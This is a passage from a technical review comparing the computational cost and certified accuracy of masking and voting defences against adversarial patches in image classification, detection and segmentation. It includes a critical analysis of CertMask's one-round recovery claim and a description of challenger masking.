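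PatchCURE needs finer masks to get close to PatchCleanser's certified accuracy. With the masks at the input, certified accuracy rises from 47.8% with six masks to 53.8% with 12 and 61.6% with 36, while clean accuracy barely changes. But going from six masks to 36 makes the system another ten times slower.

Finer masks help much less at the fast end, where the masks are applied after the last layer. Going from 14x2 to 2x2 groups there raises certified accuracy by only 2.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by seven. Small groups allow small masks, but the network then has to process each 32-pixel square separately until the final average. Reaching the high certified accuracy of 61.6% requires both small masks and many layers that can combine information from across the whole image, and those layers have to run again for every mask. Xiang and colleagues describe this as a three-way trade-off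 between robustness, accuracy on clean images and speed, driven mainly by the receptive field.

The shape of the masks matters too. PatchCleanser's fast setting is faster than PatchCURE with 14x1 groups and masks at the input, and it certifies 1.3 percentage points more images. It probably uses nine square masks, two of which can hide at most 37% of the image, whereas two of PatchCURE's 12 strips can hide 43%. Strips suit local attention because each group spans the full height of the image, but when the masks are at the input, squares make better use of each pass.

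The results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable to PatchCURE. Its fastest version had 95.3% clean accuracy and 67.6% certified robust accuracy, while ECViT reached 93.5% and 76.4% at about an eightieth of the speed. Making the early layers local also did more harm there. With 2x2 groups, going from $k=0$ to $k=3$ lowered certified accuracy from 86.5% to 80.5% and raised the speed only from 3.8 to 5.0 images per second.

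### Latency, arithmetic and memory

The next table gives the other measures of cost for the ImageNet models. Xiang and colleagues measured latency with one image at a time.

| Network or defence | $k$ | Latency (ms) | Operations (billions) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, undefended | – | 7.5 | 17.6 | 361 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 12 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 362 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 11 | 13.8 | 27.4 | 514 |
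| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 9 | 21.1 | 48.8 | 516 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 6 | 32.4 | 76.3 | 518 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 3 | 44.1 | 101.8 | 516 |
| PatchCURE, 14x2 | 0 | 54.3 | 92.0 | 516 |
| PatchCURE, 14x1 | 0 | 117.2 | 217.5 | 765 |
| PatchCURE, 2x2 | 0 | 433.3 | 1,084 | 2,182 |
| PatchCleanser, robust | – | 460.6 | 1,205 | 2,303 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE has 1.4 times the latency of the undefended network, but almost the same throughput. Rearranging the tokens into groups takes extra time, which matters more when the processor has only one image to work on. However, PatchCURE also reports throughput with one image per batch, and it is only 2% lower than the undefended network's, at 110.7 images per second compared with 113.4. At 110.7 images per second, each image takes 9.0 milliseconds, which is hard to reconcile with a latency of 10.3 milliseconds. The true slowdown for a single camera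 is small, probably between 2% and 40%.

The operation count for masking at the input with 14x2 groups also looks low. The paper lists 92.0 billion operations, fewer than for masking at the third layer, although masking at the input repeats more of the network. Six full passes alone would take 106 billion. The code may delete the hidden tokens when it masks the input, as Smoothed ViT does, instead of blanking them out. Each pass would then process five-sevenths of the tokens, and the count would correspond to about seven passes, in line with the other settings.

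Memory use depends much more on the number of masks than on the splitting point. It stays near 515 megabytes from $k=11$ down to $k=0$ because the processor holds the same number of masked copies each time. It is lower at $k=12$ because the team optimised a version of the code for that case.

A developer with computing time to spare could also use a larger network and apply the masks after its last layer. Xiang and colleagues tried this with ViT-Large, which has 24 layers. With 14x2 groups, it had a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified robust accuracy of 47.7% at 58.0 images per second. ViT-B with its last three layers repeated runs at almost the same speed, with a clean accuracy of 80.0% and a certified accuracy of 46.7% (or 46.2%, since the paper gives both). ViT-Large needs 1,203 megabytes of memory, more than twice as much as ViT-B. Otherwise, at this level of accuracy, repeating layers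 is about as good as using the same amount of computation for a single pass through a larger network.

### Retraining, convolutional networks and larger patches

Unlike PatchCleanser, PatchCURE changes how the early layers work, so the developer has to train the network for it. Xiang and colleagues started from a pretrained transformer and fine-tuned it on ImageNet, hiding random blocks of features at layer $k$ during training. The layers restricted for one splitting point are the wrong ones for another, so a developer can't simply change $k$ while the system is running. *CertMask* objects to defences with limited receptive fields because they need access to the inside of the network and only suit certain designs. Zhou and colleagues, who built their own defence on PatchCURE's code, describe PatchCURE as tightly coupled to its customised transformer and BagNet.

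The difference from PatchCleanser is smaller in practice, because PatchCleanser often needs a specially trained network too. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied PatchCleanser with 36 masks to German traffic signs. With a normally trained ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 96.1% but certified robust accuracy was only 4.8%. A mask near the centre of a sign can hide the symbol that identifies it. Without their digits, for example, speed limit signs for 30 and 80 look alike. The team then trained the network on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing masks near the centre more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while clean accuracy fell to 93.7%. PatchCURE may have the same difficulty with digits. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the version with 14x2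 groups and $k=6$ had 95.7% clean accuracy but certified only 33.8% of images.

PatchCURE also works with convolutional networks, but less well. Xiang and colleagues used BagNet for the restricted layers and put the masks after the last of these layers. These versions processed 115 to 137 images per second, a little under half the speed of an undefended ResNet-50. BagNet alone accounts for a slowdown of about 1.5 times. Much of the rest probably comes from the number of masks, since a mask of 6 by 6 features fits into BagNet-17's grid in 441 places. Clean accuracy ranged from 65.4% to 72.4%. Certified robust accuracy was 42% to 44% for the two smaller receptive fields and 35% for the largest. These results were well above what PatchGuard's rule achieved with the same networks, but no better than those of the faster transformer versions.

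As with PatchCleanser, the developer has to assume a maximum patch size. Smaller patches are easier to certify against. When Zhou and colleagues halved the patch's width to 16 pixels, the certified accuracy of PatchCURE with 14x1 groups rose from 53.4% to 63.5%.

Xiang and colleagues found that as patches get larger, certified accuracy drops fastest in the quickest version, the one with 14x2 groups and $k=12$, because of the width of its strips. A patch 66 pixels wide can touch four of the seven strips, so each mask has to cover four, and two masks together can hide the entire image. The network then has nothing visible to classify, and certification fails for almost every image. With 2x2 groups, two masks for the same patch leave at least 37% of the image visible.

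## How the cost grows with the image and the patch

The 36 masks of PatchCleanser and the 224 strips of De-randomized Smoothing are figures for one test, with 224-pixel images and a 32-pixel patch. For other sizes, the cost of labelling an image is a product of two factors:

$$\text{computation per image} = \text{passes per image} \times \text{computation per pass}$$

A larger image makes every pass slower, but it slows the undefended network by the same proportion. If each pass processes a whole image, the overhead factor therefore depends only on the number of passes. The total computation, which determines how much hardware and electricity an operator needs, depends on both the number of passes and the image size.

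### A fixed number of masks or a fixed stride

PatchCleanser takes the number of masks as a setting and works out how wide they have to be. With $k^2$ masks, an image $n$ pixels wide and a patch $p$ pixels wide, the mask width $m$ as a share of the image is roughly

$$\frac{m}{n} \approx \frac{p}{n} + \frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{p}{n}\right)$$

The right-hand side depends on the patch and image widths only through their ratio, $p/n$. In the usual test, the patch is a seventh of the image's width and $k$ is 6, so each mask is two-sevenths of the image's width. A 448-pixel image with a 64-pixel patch has the same proportions and needs the same 36 masks. If the patch grows relative to the image, the first round still takes 36 passes, but each mask hides more of the image and accuracy falls.

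A developer could instead keep the masks small relative to the patch by setting the stride to a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the patch width. The number of masks is then

$$k^2 = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{\alpha p} \right\rceil^2 \approx \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{n}{p} - 1\right)^2$$

For small patches, the number of masks grows roughly as $(n/p)^2$. PatchCleanser's default stride of 33 pixels for a 32-pixel patch makes $\alpha$ about 1. At these settings, a 448-pixel image needs 13² = 169 masks and an 896-pixel image needs 27² = 729. Larger patches need fewer masks. Nine are enough for a 64-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, but each is 117 pixels wide and two of them can hide 54% of the image.

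Whether a bigger image needs more passes depends on why it is bigger. A sharper camera pointed at the same scene adds pixels to both the patch and the image, so the ratio of patch to image stays the same. A camera with a wider view may record the same sticker at the same pixel size in a larger image, but 36 masks may still be enough. On a 448-pixel image with a 32-pixel patch, each mask would be 101 pixels wide and hide 5% of the image, compared with 8% in the usual test. Using more, smaller masks helps mainly when the objects are as small in pixels as they were in the smaller image.

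The number of masks grows more slowly when each mask spans the full height of the image, because the masks move in only one direction. PatchCURE's 32-pixel strips need six masks at 224 pixels, 13 at 448 and 27 at 896.

### More columns, more votes

In a vote over strips, the number of passes is the image width divided by the stride, whatever the size of the patch. With a stride of one, images 224, 448 and 896 pixels wide need 224, 448 and 896 passes. In a vote over blocks, the number grows with the square of the width, so the same images need 50,176, 200,704 and 802,816 passes.

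Lengthening the stride in proportion to the image stops this growth. Strides of 10, 20 and 40 pixels give 23 strips at all three sizes. If the strips and the patch also widen in proportion, the patch overlaps about the same share of the strips as before, and the winning label needs about the same share of the votes.

### What a larger image does to each pass

A convolutional network does about four times as much arithmetic when the image doubles in width, because there are four times as many positions to process. A vision transformer does slightly more than that. ViT-B has 12 layers and represents each token by $d$ = 768 numbers. For $N$ tokens, it needs about

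$$12\,(12Nd^2 + 2N^2d)$$

operations, where the second term is the one for attention. For the 196 tokens of a 224-pixel image, the formula gives 17.4 billion operations, close to the 17.6 billion in the PatchCURE benchmark.

At 448 pixels there are 784 tokens. The first term is four times as large as at 224 pixels, and the second term, attention, is 16 times as large. Because attention is only 4% of the total at 224 pixels, the whole pass needs 4.5 times as much arithmetic. At 896 pixels there are 3,136 tokens, attention makes up 40% of the total, and a pass needs 26 times as much arithmetic as at 224.

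The next table shows the product of the two factors, measured in undefended passes of ViT-B over a 224-pixel image. For masking, it counts only the first round. The strips are 19, 38 and 76 pixels wide, so that they show the same share of the image at every image size.

| Method | Passes at 224, 448 and 896 pixels | Computation at 224 | Computation at 448 | Computation at 896 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
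| Undefended | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 26 |
| Masking, 36 masks | 36, 36, 36 | 36 | 162 | 930 |
| Masking, 32-pixel patch, stride 33 | 36, 169, 729 | 36 | 759 | 18,800 |
| Strips, stride 1 | 224, 448, 896 | 224 | 2,010 | 23,100 |
| Strips, stride 1, hidden tokens deleted | 224, 448, 896 | 33 | 207 | 1,490 |
| Strips, stride 10, 20 or 40, hidden tokens deleted | 23, 23, 23 | 3.4 | 10 | 37 |

Deleting the hidden tokens changes how the voting rows grow, as well as their size. On a large image, a strip keeps about a tenth of the tokens, so attention within it needs about a hundredth of the comparisons. With a stride of one, the overhead relative to an undefended pass at the same image size rises from 33 to 58 as the image grows, instead of from 224 to 896. With the longer strides, it falls from 3.4 to 1.4.

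These figures count arithmetic operations and don't capture how inefficiently short strips run on a graphics processor, which the measurements of Smoothed ViT showed. That inefficiency should shrink on larger images because their strips contain more tokens. A 76-pixel strip of an 896-pixel image has over 300 tokens, more than a whole 224-pixel image. Masking gains little from deleting the hidden tokens because each mask hides so few.

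For ordinary classification, a developer can avoid most of this growth by first shrinking every image to 224 pixels. The patch shrinks too, though the masks have to allow for a pixel or so of blurring at its edges. Enlarging images increases the computation. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 to 224 pixels for PatchCleanser, while De-randomized Smoothing processed them at their original size. They warn that these choices greatly affect running times, which makes it hard to compare the times of different defences on CIFAR-10.

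### Larger patches with the same 36 masks

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a ViT on ImageNet against patches of increasing size, using 36 masks each time. The table adds the mask sizes calculated from the formula.

| Patch width (pixels) | Share of image | Mask width (pixels) | Hidden by two masks, at most | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
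| 64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | above 80% | 46.1% |
| 112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | above 80% | 20.5% |

The minimum number of passes is the same in every row, so a larger patch lowers certified accuracy instead of increasing computation. Clean accuracy falls much less, except when the patch is 192 pixels wide, where it drops to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

Certification depends on the number and position of the masks as well as their size. With four masks and a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 128 pixels wide, almost the same as in the last row of the table, which uses 36 masks. PatchCleanser certified 44.3% of images with the four masks but only 20.5% with the 36. With 36 masks, the network must classify the image correctly under many more pairs of masks. Some of the 36 also cover the middle of the image, where the object usually is, whereas the four sit in the corners.

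Voting defences fail at smaller patch sizes. De-randomized Smoothing certified nothing once the patch reached 96 pixels. Even with strips only 19 pixels wide, a 96-pixel patch can overlap 114 of the 224 strips. The vote condition then requires the winning label to lead by more than 228 votes, which is impossible with 224 strips. Extra computation would not help, because the system already uses every possible strip.

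### Guessing the patch size wrong

PatchCleanser's masks depend on an assumed patch size. The default masks cover every 32-pixel patch but not every 33-pixel one. The first mask in a row hides pixels 0 to 63 and the second hides pixels 33 to 96, so a patch on pixels 32 to 64 sticks out of both by one pixel. Underestimating the patch size by one pixel therefore invalidates the proof, even though an attacker might find it hard to do much with that pixel.

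Overestimating the patch size adds no first-round passes, because the developer can keep 36 masks and widen them. Xiang and colleagues found that clean accuracy barely changed when they overestimated the area of a 32-pixel patch, while certified robust accuracy fell gradually. The certification check depends only on the masks, so masks designed for a 64-pixel patch certify the same images whether the real patch is 64 pixels wide or 32. Assuming four times the true area should therefore lower certified accuracy from about 62% to 46%, which is still well above the 26.0% that PatchGuard reaches when it assumes the correct size.

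Using more, narrower masks to recover the lost accuracy helps only up to a point. If the defence assumes a 64-pixel patch, each mask must be at least 64 pixels wide, the same width as the default masks for a 32-pixel patch. Reaching that minimum would take 161² = 25,921 masks.

### Several patches at once

One mask may not cover several patches, so against $K$ patches PatchCleanser has to try every combination of $K$ masks in the first round. It can certify an image only if the network labels the image correctly under every combination of $2K$ masks, because double-masking applies one combination of $K$ masks on top of another.

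With 36 basic masks and two patches, the first round has 666 inputs, made up of 630 pairs and 36 single masks. These are the same 666 masked images that certification uses for one patch. The system could leave out the single masks, since any pair that includes a mask hiding both patches also hides them. At about 19 milliseconds per pass, the speed in the original PatchCleanser tests, the first round alone would take over 12 seconds. Each combination that gives a disagreeing prediction could require up to 666 more passes.

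The number of inputs needed for certification grows even faster. Certifying an image against two patches means checking all 66,711 distinct ways to apply up to four of the 36 masks, 100 times as many as for one patch. At the same speed, this would take about 21 minutes per image, though the check can stop at the first wrong label. For three patches, the first round would have 7,806 inputs. The number of first-round inputs for $K$ patches grows roughly as $(k^2)^K/K!$, so each additional patch multiplies the work by a large factor.

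Xiang and colleagues tested two square patches, each covering 1% of the image, on 500 random images from each dataset. They compared these with one square patch covering 2%, which gives the attacker the same number of pixels. They also tested a single rectangular patch of unknown shape.

| Attacker's patch | Certified, ImageNet | Certified, ImageNette | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
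| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Any 1% rectangle | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |

Splitting one 2% patch into two 1% patches lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 17 points, partly because the masks hide more of the image. With 36 basic masks, a 1% patch needs masks about 55 pixels wide, and four of them can hide 24% of the image, compared with 16% for the two masks that a single 2% patch requires. The network also has to classify many more masked images correctly.

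Voting needs no extra passes to handle a second patch, but the winning label needs a larger lead, which lowers certified accuracy. Two patches of 22 pixels can together overlap 2 × (22 + 19 − 1) = 80 of the 224 strips, so the winning label has to lead by more than 160 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs 193 of them, compared with 163 for one 32-pixel patch.

### Patches of unknown shape

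A long, thin patch with the same area as the assumed square could extend beyond the masks. A rectangle covering 1% of a 224-pixel image has at most 502 pixels, so it could be anything from a 22 by 22 square to a line two pixels high across the whole image. A single square mask large enough to cover all these shapes would hide the entire image.

Xiang and colleagues solved this with six rectangles (height by width, in pixels): 5 by 224, 12 by 83, 23 by 38, 39 by 20, 84 by 12 and 224 by 5. Every allowed patch fits inside at least one of them. A patch at most five pixels high fits in the first, however wide it is. A patch six to 12 pixels high fits in the second, because it can be at most 83 pixels wide (502/6, rounded down). The same reasoning works for the other four. The defence builds a mask set for each rectangle and runs double-masking on all the sets together.

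With six mask positions along each axis, the four middle rectangles need 36 masks each. The two that span the image need six each, since they can move in only one direction. The total is 156 masks, so the first round takes 4.3 times as many passes as for a square. Certification would involve 12,246 distinct cases instead of 666.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher than with a square, at 85.4% compared with 84.2%. The difference is only six images out of 500, but Xiang and colleagues plausibly suggest that a larger mask set makes the second round stricter, so a wrong minority label is less likely to win. Certified accuracy fell by 18 points because the check includes pairs of long masks that hide much more of the image than two square ones.

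### Many labels in one image

A multi-label classifier has to report every kind of object in an image, such as the car, bicycle and people in a street scene. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each one. Each pass through the network gives a score for every class, so the questions can all share the same masked images. On MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 classes, this avoids multiplying the cost by 80.

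They still can't share everything. The table gives the median time per image for a ViT processing 384-pixel images one at a time. The single-class version computes the answer for only one class.

| Masks | Single class (ms) | All 80 classes (ms) | Slowdown, single class | Slowdown, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | – | 1 |
| 4 | 201 | 317 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 16 | 675 | 1,892 | 22 | 61 |
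| 36 | 1,451 | 5,669 | 47 | 182 |

Going from four masks to 36 is a ninefold increase. The time for a single class grows 7.2-fold, roughly in line with that, but the time for all classes grows 18-fold. Jacob and colleagues attribute the extra time to second rounds. With more classes, the prediction for at least one of them is more likely to change under some mask. More masks also make such a change more likely for each class, and they lengthen each second round. If the median single-class image needs no second round, the times for 36 masks correspond to about three disagreeing masks per image when all classes are included.

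Using 36 masks is hard to justify for this task, because using 16 makes the system three times as fast and lowers both clean and certified average precision by at most two points. With 36 masks and specially trained networks, Jacob and colleagues reached a certified average precision of 44.9% and an average precision on clean images of 85.3%, compared with 91.1% without the defence.

Larger patches reduce performance here much as they do in ordinary classification. With 36 masks and no special training, increasing the patch size from 2% to 8% lowered average precision on clean images from 83.8% to 80.1% and certified average precision from 38.0% to 19.7%.

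### Object detection and segmentation

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends object detectors against patches that hide objects. The number of masks it uses doesn't depend on the patch's size or shape. It draws $k$ vertical and $k$ horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector on each side of each line, with the other side hidden. Any line that doesn't cross the patch leaves one side free of it. This takes $4k$ passes, plus one on the whole image, for a total of 121 with the default of 30 lines in each direction.

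Because the masks stay the same, the system does not have to guess the patch size when in use. On the VOC dataset, for patches covering 1% of the image with proportions from 16:1 to 1:16, the share of objects certified against a patch placed on the object itself stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%. For patches further away, the share hardly changed with shape, or with size up to 10% of the image. However, the guarantee is weaker than in classification, because the detector only has to find some part of the object and name it correctly.

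ObjectSeeker certifies more objects with a finer grid of lines, but the gain is small beyond 30 lines. If inference must take less than about 20 times as long as the undefended detector, an older defence, DetectorGuard, certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker and takes only about twice as long as the undefended detector. ObjectSeeker's passes can run in parallel, and using eight graphics cards made it 6.6 times faster. With further optimisations, it reached 40 milliseconds per image, fast enough for video at 25 frames per second.

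Defending against two patches again requires pairs of masks. The team reduced the basic set to 40 masks for this test, but these still form up to 820 combinations. Two patches have more than $10^{11}$ possible pairs of positions on a typical image, so the team checked only one pair in 2,500, on 200 images. The certified share against two 0.5% patches on the object was 5.1%, and checking every pair could lower that figure but not raise it.

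In semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, the number of passes can stay very small. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) divide the image into columns as wide as the patch and use five masks. The first mask leaves columns 1, 6, 11 and so on visible, and the second leaves columns 2, 7, 12, so each column is visible under exactly one of the five masks. A second network fills in the hidden columns before the segmentation network runs.

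A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five results. If all five agree on a pixel's label, at least three, a majority, will still agree after an attack. A larger image has more columns and a larger patch makes them wider, but the number of masks stays at five. Two other layouts of visible blocks, in which a patch can affect three or four results, need seven and nine masks to keep a majority.

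The main difficulty is that each mask hides four-fifths of the image, so each pass has to reconstruct the scene from the remaining fifth before labelling it. On ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, Yatsura and colleagues certified 46% of pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image. The 2,000 validation images took about 1.2 hours on five V100 graphics cards, or 11 seconds of GPU time per image. The same passes produce both the labels and the certificates.

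## Whether one round of masks is enough

PatchCleanser adds a second round of masks whenever its first-round predictions disagree, so in the worst case the number of passes grows with the square of the number of masks. *CertMask*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, argues that one round is enough. The number of passes would then grow only in proportion to the number of masks, and the paper reports that its defence also certifies more images.

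Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, *CertMask* reports a certified robust accuracy of 75.5% with a ViT, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. With a ResNet, the figures are 69.8% and 53.0%. Clean accuracy is about the same for both defences. The paper's extended version also compares these results with a ViT trained by a variant of Greedy Cutout, which reached 64.9%. If both claims were correct, much of PatchCleanser's overhead would be unnecessary.

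### Covering every patch several times

CertMask uses square masks on a fixed grid, as PatchCleanser does. Take one axis of the image, a patch $p$ pixels wide and a mask $m$ pixels wide that starts at $x$. The mask hides the whole patch exactly when the centre $C$ of the patch satisfies

$$x + \frac{p}{2} \;\le\; C \;\le\; x + m - \frac{p}{2}$$

In two dimensions, a mask covers the whole patch only if the patch's centre lies in an inner square of side $m - p$. To cover all possible patches, these inner squares must therefore cover the image. The masks are larger than the inner squares, so they overlap.

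The team also wants each patch to be hidden by several masks. They call this $k$-fold coverage, where $k$ is the number of masks that hide the whole patch, and they describe two ways to achieve it. Replicated tiling uses every mask of the basic grid $k$ times. Offset tiling splits $k$ into two factors, $k = a \times b$, and moves the masks closer together, to a spacing of $(m-p)/a$ horizontally and $(m-p)/b$ vertically. A mask that runs over one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. For an image $n$ pixels wide, offset tiling takes

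$$\left\lceil \frac{a\,n}{m-p} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{b\,n}{m-p} \right\rceil$$

masks. The main experiments use offset tiling with $k = 3 \times 2 = 6$.

Replicated tiling adds nothing to the basic grid. A network gives the same label each time it sees the same masked image, so six copies of a mask produce six identical labels. In the published results for ImageNet with a 3% patch, replicated tiling with $k=6$ had the same clean accuracy (82.0%) and certified robust accuracy (78.6%) as a single grid.

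The team's basic grid uses more masks than necessary, although the team describes it as optimal. Their lower bound on the number of masks assumes that the patch's centre can lie anywhere in the image, even on the edge, where half the patch would be outside. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the bound gives two masks per axis even when each mask is as large as the image and one would hide every patch. With 48-pixel masks, it gives 14 per axis, or 196 in total, whereas PatchCleanser's spacing rule covers the same patches with 12 per axis, or 144.

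### How many passes one round takes

The 75.5% result used masks 48 pixels wide against a 32-pixel patch, so the inner square is 16 pixels wide. With $k = 3 \times 2$, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Every image needs a separate forward pass for each mask, whether or not it contains a patch.

PatchCleanser's default takes 36 passes on an image where all the predictions agree, and it averaged about 68 per clean image in the PatchCURE benchmark. CertMask would need 1,176 passes, about 17 times as many as PatchCleanser on a typical image. In the original PatchCleanser tests, one pass of the undefended ViT took 16.7 milliseconds, and PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image. At 16.7 milliseconds per pass, CertMask would take about 20 seconds.

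Comparing linear with quadratic scaling hides this difference because the two defences use different numbers of masks. PatchCleanser needs at most 36² = 1,296 passes, hardly more than CertMask needs every time. Storing predictions lowers that limit to 666. Saxena and colleagues' traffic-sign system computes all 666 predictions once per image and uses them for both inference and certification.

Xiang and colleagues point out that few predictions from different masks usually disagree on a clean image, so in practice the computation is already proportional to the number of masks. The quadratic term matters only when an attacker causes many disagreements.

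CertMask could use fewer masks by making them wider. The table applies the formula to a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image.

| Mask width (pixels) | Hidden by one mask | Masks, $k=1$ | Masks, $k=3\times2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3% | 784 | 4,704 |
| 48 | 5% | 196 | 1,176 |
| 56 | 6% | 100 | 532 |
| 64 | 8% | 49 | 294 |
| 88 | 15% | 16 | 96 |
| 120 | 29% | 9 | 48 |

Wider masks also hide more of the object. In the team's own test with a ViT and $k=6$, widening the masks from 40 to 120 pixels lowered certified robust accuracy from about 76% to 62%. At 120 pixels, the formula gives about 50 masks, so CertMask would need roughly as many passes as PatchCleanser and would certify about as many images. So even if the reported results are accurate, most of the gain in accuracy comes with far more computation.

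Small patches require the most computation. For CIFAR-10, the team enlarged the images to 224 pixels and used 16-pixel masks against patches covering 0.4% of the image. Each patch is 14 pixels wide after enlargement, which leaves an inner square two pixels wide. The formula gives 336 × 224 = 75,264 masks per image.

Neither version of the paper gives a running time or links to code, so nobody outside the team can check how many masks the experiments used. In the discussion of results, the team writes that a higher $k$ reduces the number of masks, but in their formula the number grows in proportion to $k$. In an appendix to the extended version, they describe the same effect as the formula and warn of longer running times and higher energy use.

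### Choosing the label

The number of passes would matter less if one round gave a recovery guarantee that PatchCleanser could not match. If all the masked images get the same label, CertMask returns that label. If the labels differ but one appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that one, on the reasoning that the $k$ masks hiding the patch should all give the correct label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

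Suppose there are ten masks, $k$ is 1, and a photograph of a dog gets the label "dog" under all ten. An attacker adds a patch. One mask hides it completely and still gives "dog". Of the other nine, eight give "cup" and one gives "dog", perhaps because that mask hides most of the patch. "Dog" now appears twice and "cup" eight times. No label appears exactly once, so the system falls back on the most common label and returns "cup".

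The attacker can also win by changing the result for only one mask. If nine masks give "dog" and one gives "cup", the system returns "cup" because that label appears exactly once. Changing the rule from "exactly $k$" to "at least $k$" would not help, because both labels would then qualify in both cases.

Some patch positions break the rule even if the attacker has no control over individual predictions. With 48-pixel masks spaced 16 pixels apart, each mask can hide a 32-pixel patch in 17 positions along an axis, so neighbouring masks share one position. If the patch is at a shared position along both axes, four masks hide it completely. All four masked images are classified as "dog", so "dog" can't appear exactly once. If the other masked images are classified as "cup", the system returns "cup". The team's theorems guarantee at least $k$ covering masks, but the return rule requires exactly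 $k$.

The rule can return a wrong label even when there is no patch. If a single mask hides the dog's head and the network outputs "fox", then with $k=1$ the system returns "fox", however many other masks give "dog". This probably explains why clean accuracy for the 3% patch rose from 82.0% with $k=1$ to 84.5% with $k=6$, close to the undefended network's 84.8%. With a higher $k$, a wrong label has to appear exactly $k$ times, which happens less often by accident.

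The four theorems in *CertMask* concern only the masks, not the returned label. The first gives the condition for a mask to hide a patch, the second and third give lower bounds on the number of masks, and the fourth shows that replicated tiling uses at most twice the lower bound. The proofs in the extended version are also about coverage. Neither version adds a condition on the network's predictions that would rule out the cases above.

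### Why labels from one round are ambiguous

No other way of counting the labels would solve the problem. Suppose the model predicts "dog" under mask A and "cup" under the other nine masks. The image may show a dog with a patch that only mask A hides. It may equally show a cup with a patch that only mask B hides, if the attacker has changed the prediction under mask A and left the others unchanged. The ten labels are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the labels gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in one.

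Adding a second mask can distinguish the two cases. If the image shows a dog and mask A hides the patch, adding any other mask should still give "dog". If the image shows a cup and mask B hides the patch, applying A and B together should give "cup". PatchCleanser makes this comparison in its second round.

A single round can recover the label if each mask hides most of the image. In the segmentation defence of Yatsura and colleagues, each of the five masks hides about four-fifths of the image, so a patch can influence only a minority of the results. De-randomized Smoothing also needs only one round because it hides most of the image in every pass, but this reduces its accuracy. CertMask's masks each hide only 5% of the image. Apart from the shared positions, only six of its 1,176 predictions are certain to be free of the patch, and the attacker may influence the other 1,170.

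### What the 75.5% probably measures

CertMask defines certified robust accuracy as the share of images for which its certification procedure shows that no patch can change the prediction, but the paper does not include the procedure. The results suggest that the check requires the network to label the clean image correctly under each mask individually, and does not test pairs of masks.

That check would be much easier to pass than PatchCleanser's. One 48-pixel mask hides 5% of the image, whereas two of PatchCleanser's default masks can hide 16%. The check would also explain why certified robust accuracy falls as $k$ grows, from 78.6% with one grid to 74.0% with $k=6$, since more predictions have to be correct when there are more masks. The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, a defence that uses single masks only to detect patches.

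Correct predictions under single masks can't guarantee recovery, even for a system with unlimited computing time. Imagine three images, each with two small pictures side by side:

- The first image shows a dog on the left and a dog on the right, and its correct label is "dog".
- The second shows a cup on the left and a cup on the right, and its correct label is "cup".
- The third shows a cup on the left and a dog on the right.

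If a mask can hide only one of the pictures at a time, the first image always still shows a dog and the second still shows a cup. A good network would label both correctly under every mask, so both would pass the check. But an attacker can make the third image from the first by pasting a cup over the left-hand dog, or from the second by pasting a dog over the right-hand cup. If the certificates for both originals were valid, the system would have to answer both "dog" and "cup" for the same image, which is impossible.

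PatchCleanser avoids the contradiction by checking pairs of masks. With both pictures hidden, the first and second images are identical, so the network gives them the same label. That label is wrong for at least one of them, which therefore fails certification. If an image has only two clues to its label, each small enough for a patch to replace, no defence can safely certify every version of it.

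The 75.5% should therefore not count as a recovery result. If the check is the one the figures suggest, 75.5% is a reasonable estimate of how often CertMask could detect an attack, because a patch that changed the label under most masks would still leave the correct label under at least one. The reported 13-point advantage over PatchCleanser would then compare detection with recovery. The CertMask team attributes the advantage partly to PatchCleanser's use of random masks, but PatchCleanser's masks also lie on a fixed grid.

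Defences published later in 2026 still use second masks for recovery. Zhou and colleagues say that disagreement between predictions under single masks can detect a patch, and that extending the method to pairs of masks recovers the label. They treat PatchCURE as the best existing masking defence and don't mention CertMask. Saxena and colleagues use double-masking unchanged and don't mention CertMask either. *CertVLA* (2026) adapts masking to networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It accepts the action predicted under one mask only if the predictions with each second mask added are consistent with it.

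### Challenger masking

A recovery rule with a linear worst case had already existed since the original PatchCleanser paper. In an appendix, Xiang and colleagues describe challenger masking, which replaces the second round of double-masking with a knockout contest between masks. It works as follows:

1. The system runs the network once for each mask and returns the label if all the predictions agree.
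2. If they disagree, it picks one mask at random as the current winner.
3. It picks at random a challenger, another mask with a different label, and runs the network on the image with both masks applied.
4. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger becomes the winner and the old winner drops out. Otherwise, the challenger drops out.
5. The contest continues until all the remaining masks have the same label, which the system returns.

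A result that matches neither label counts in favour of the current winner.

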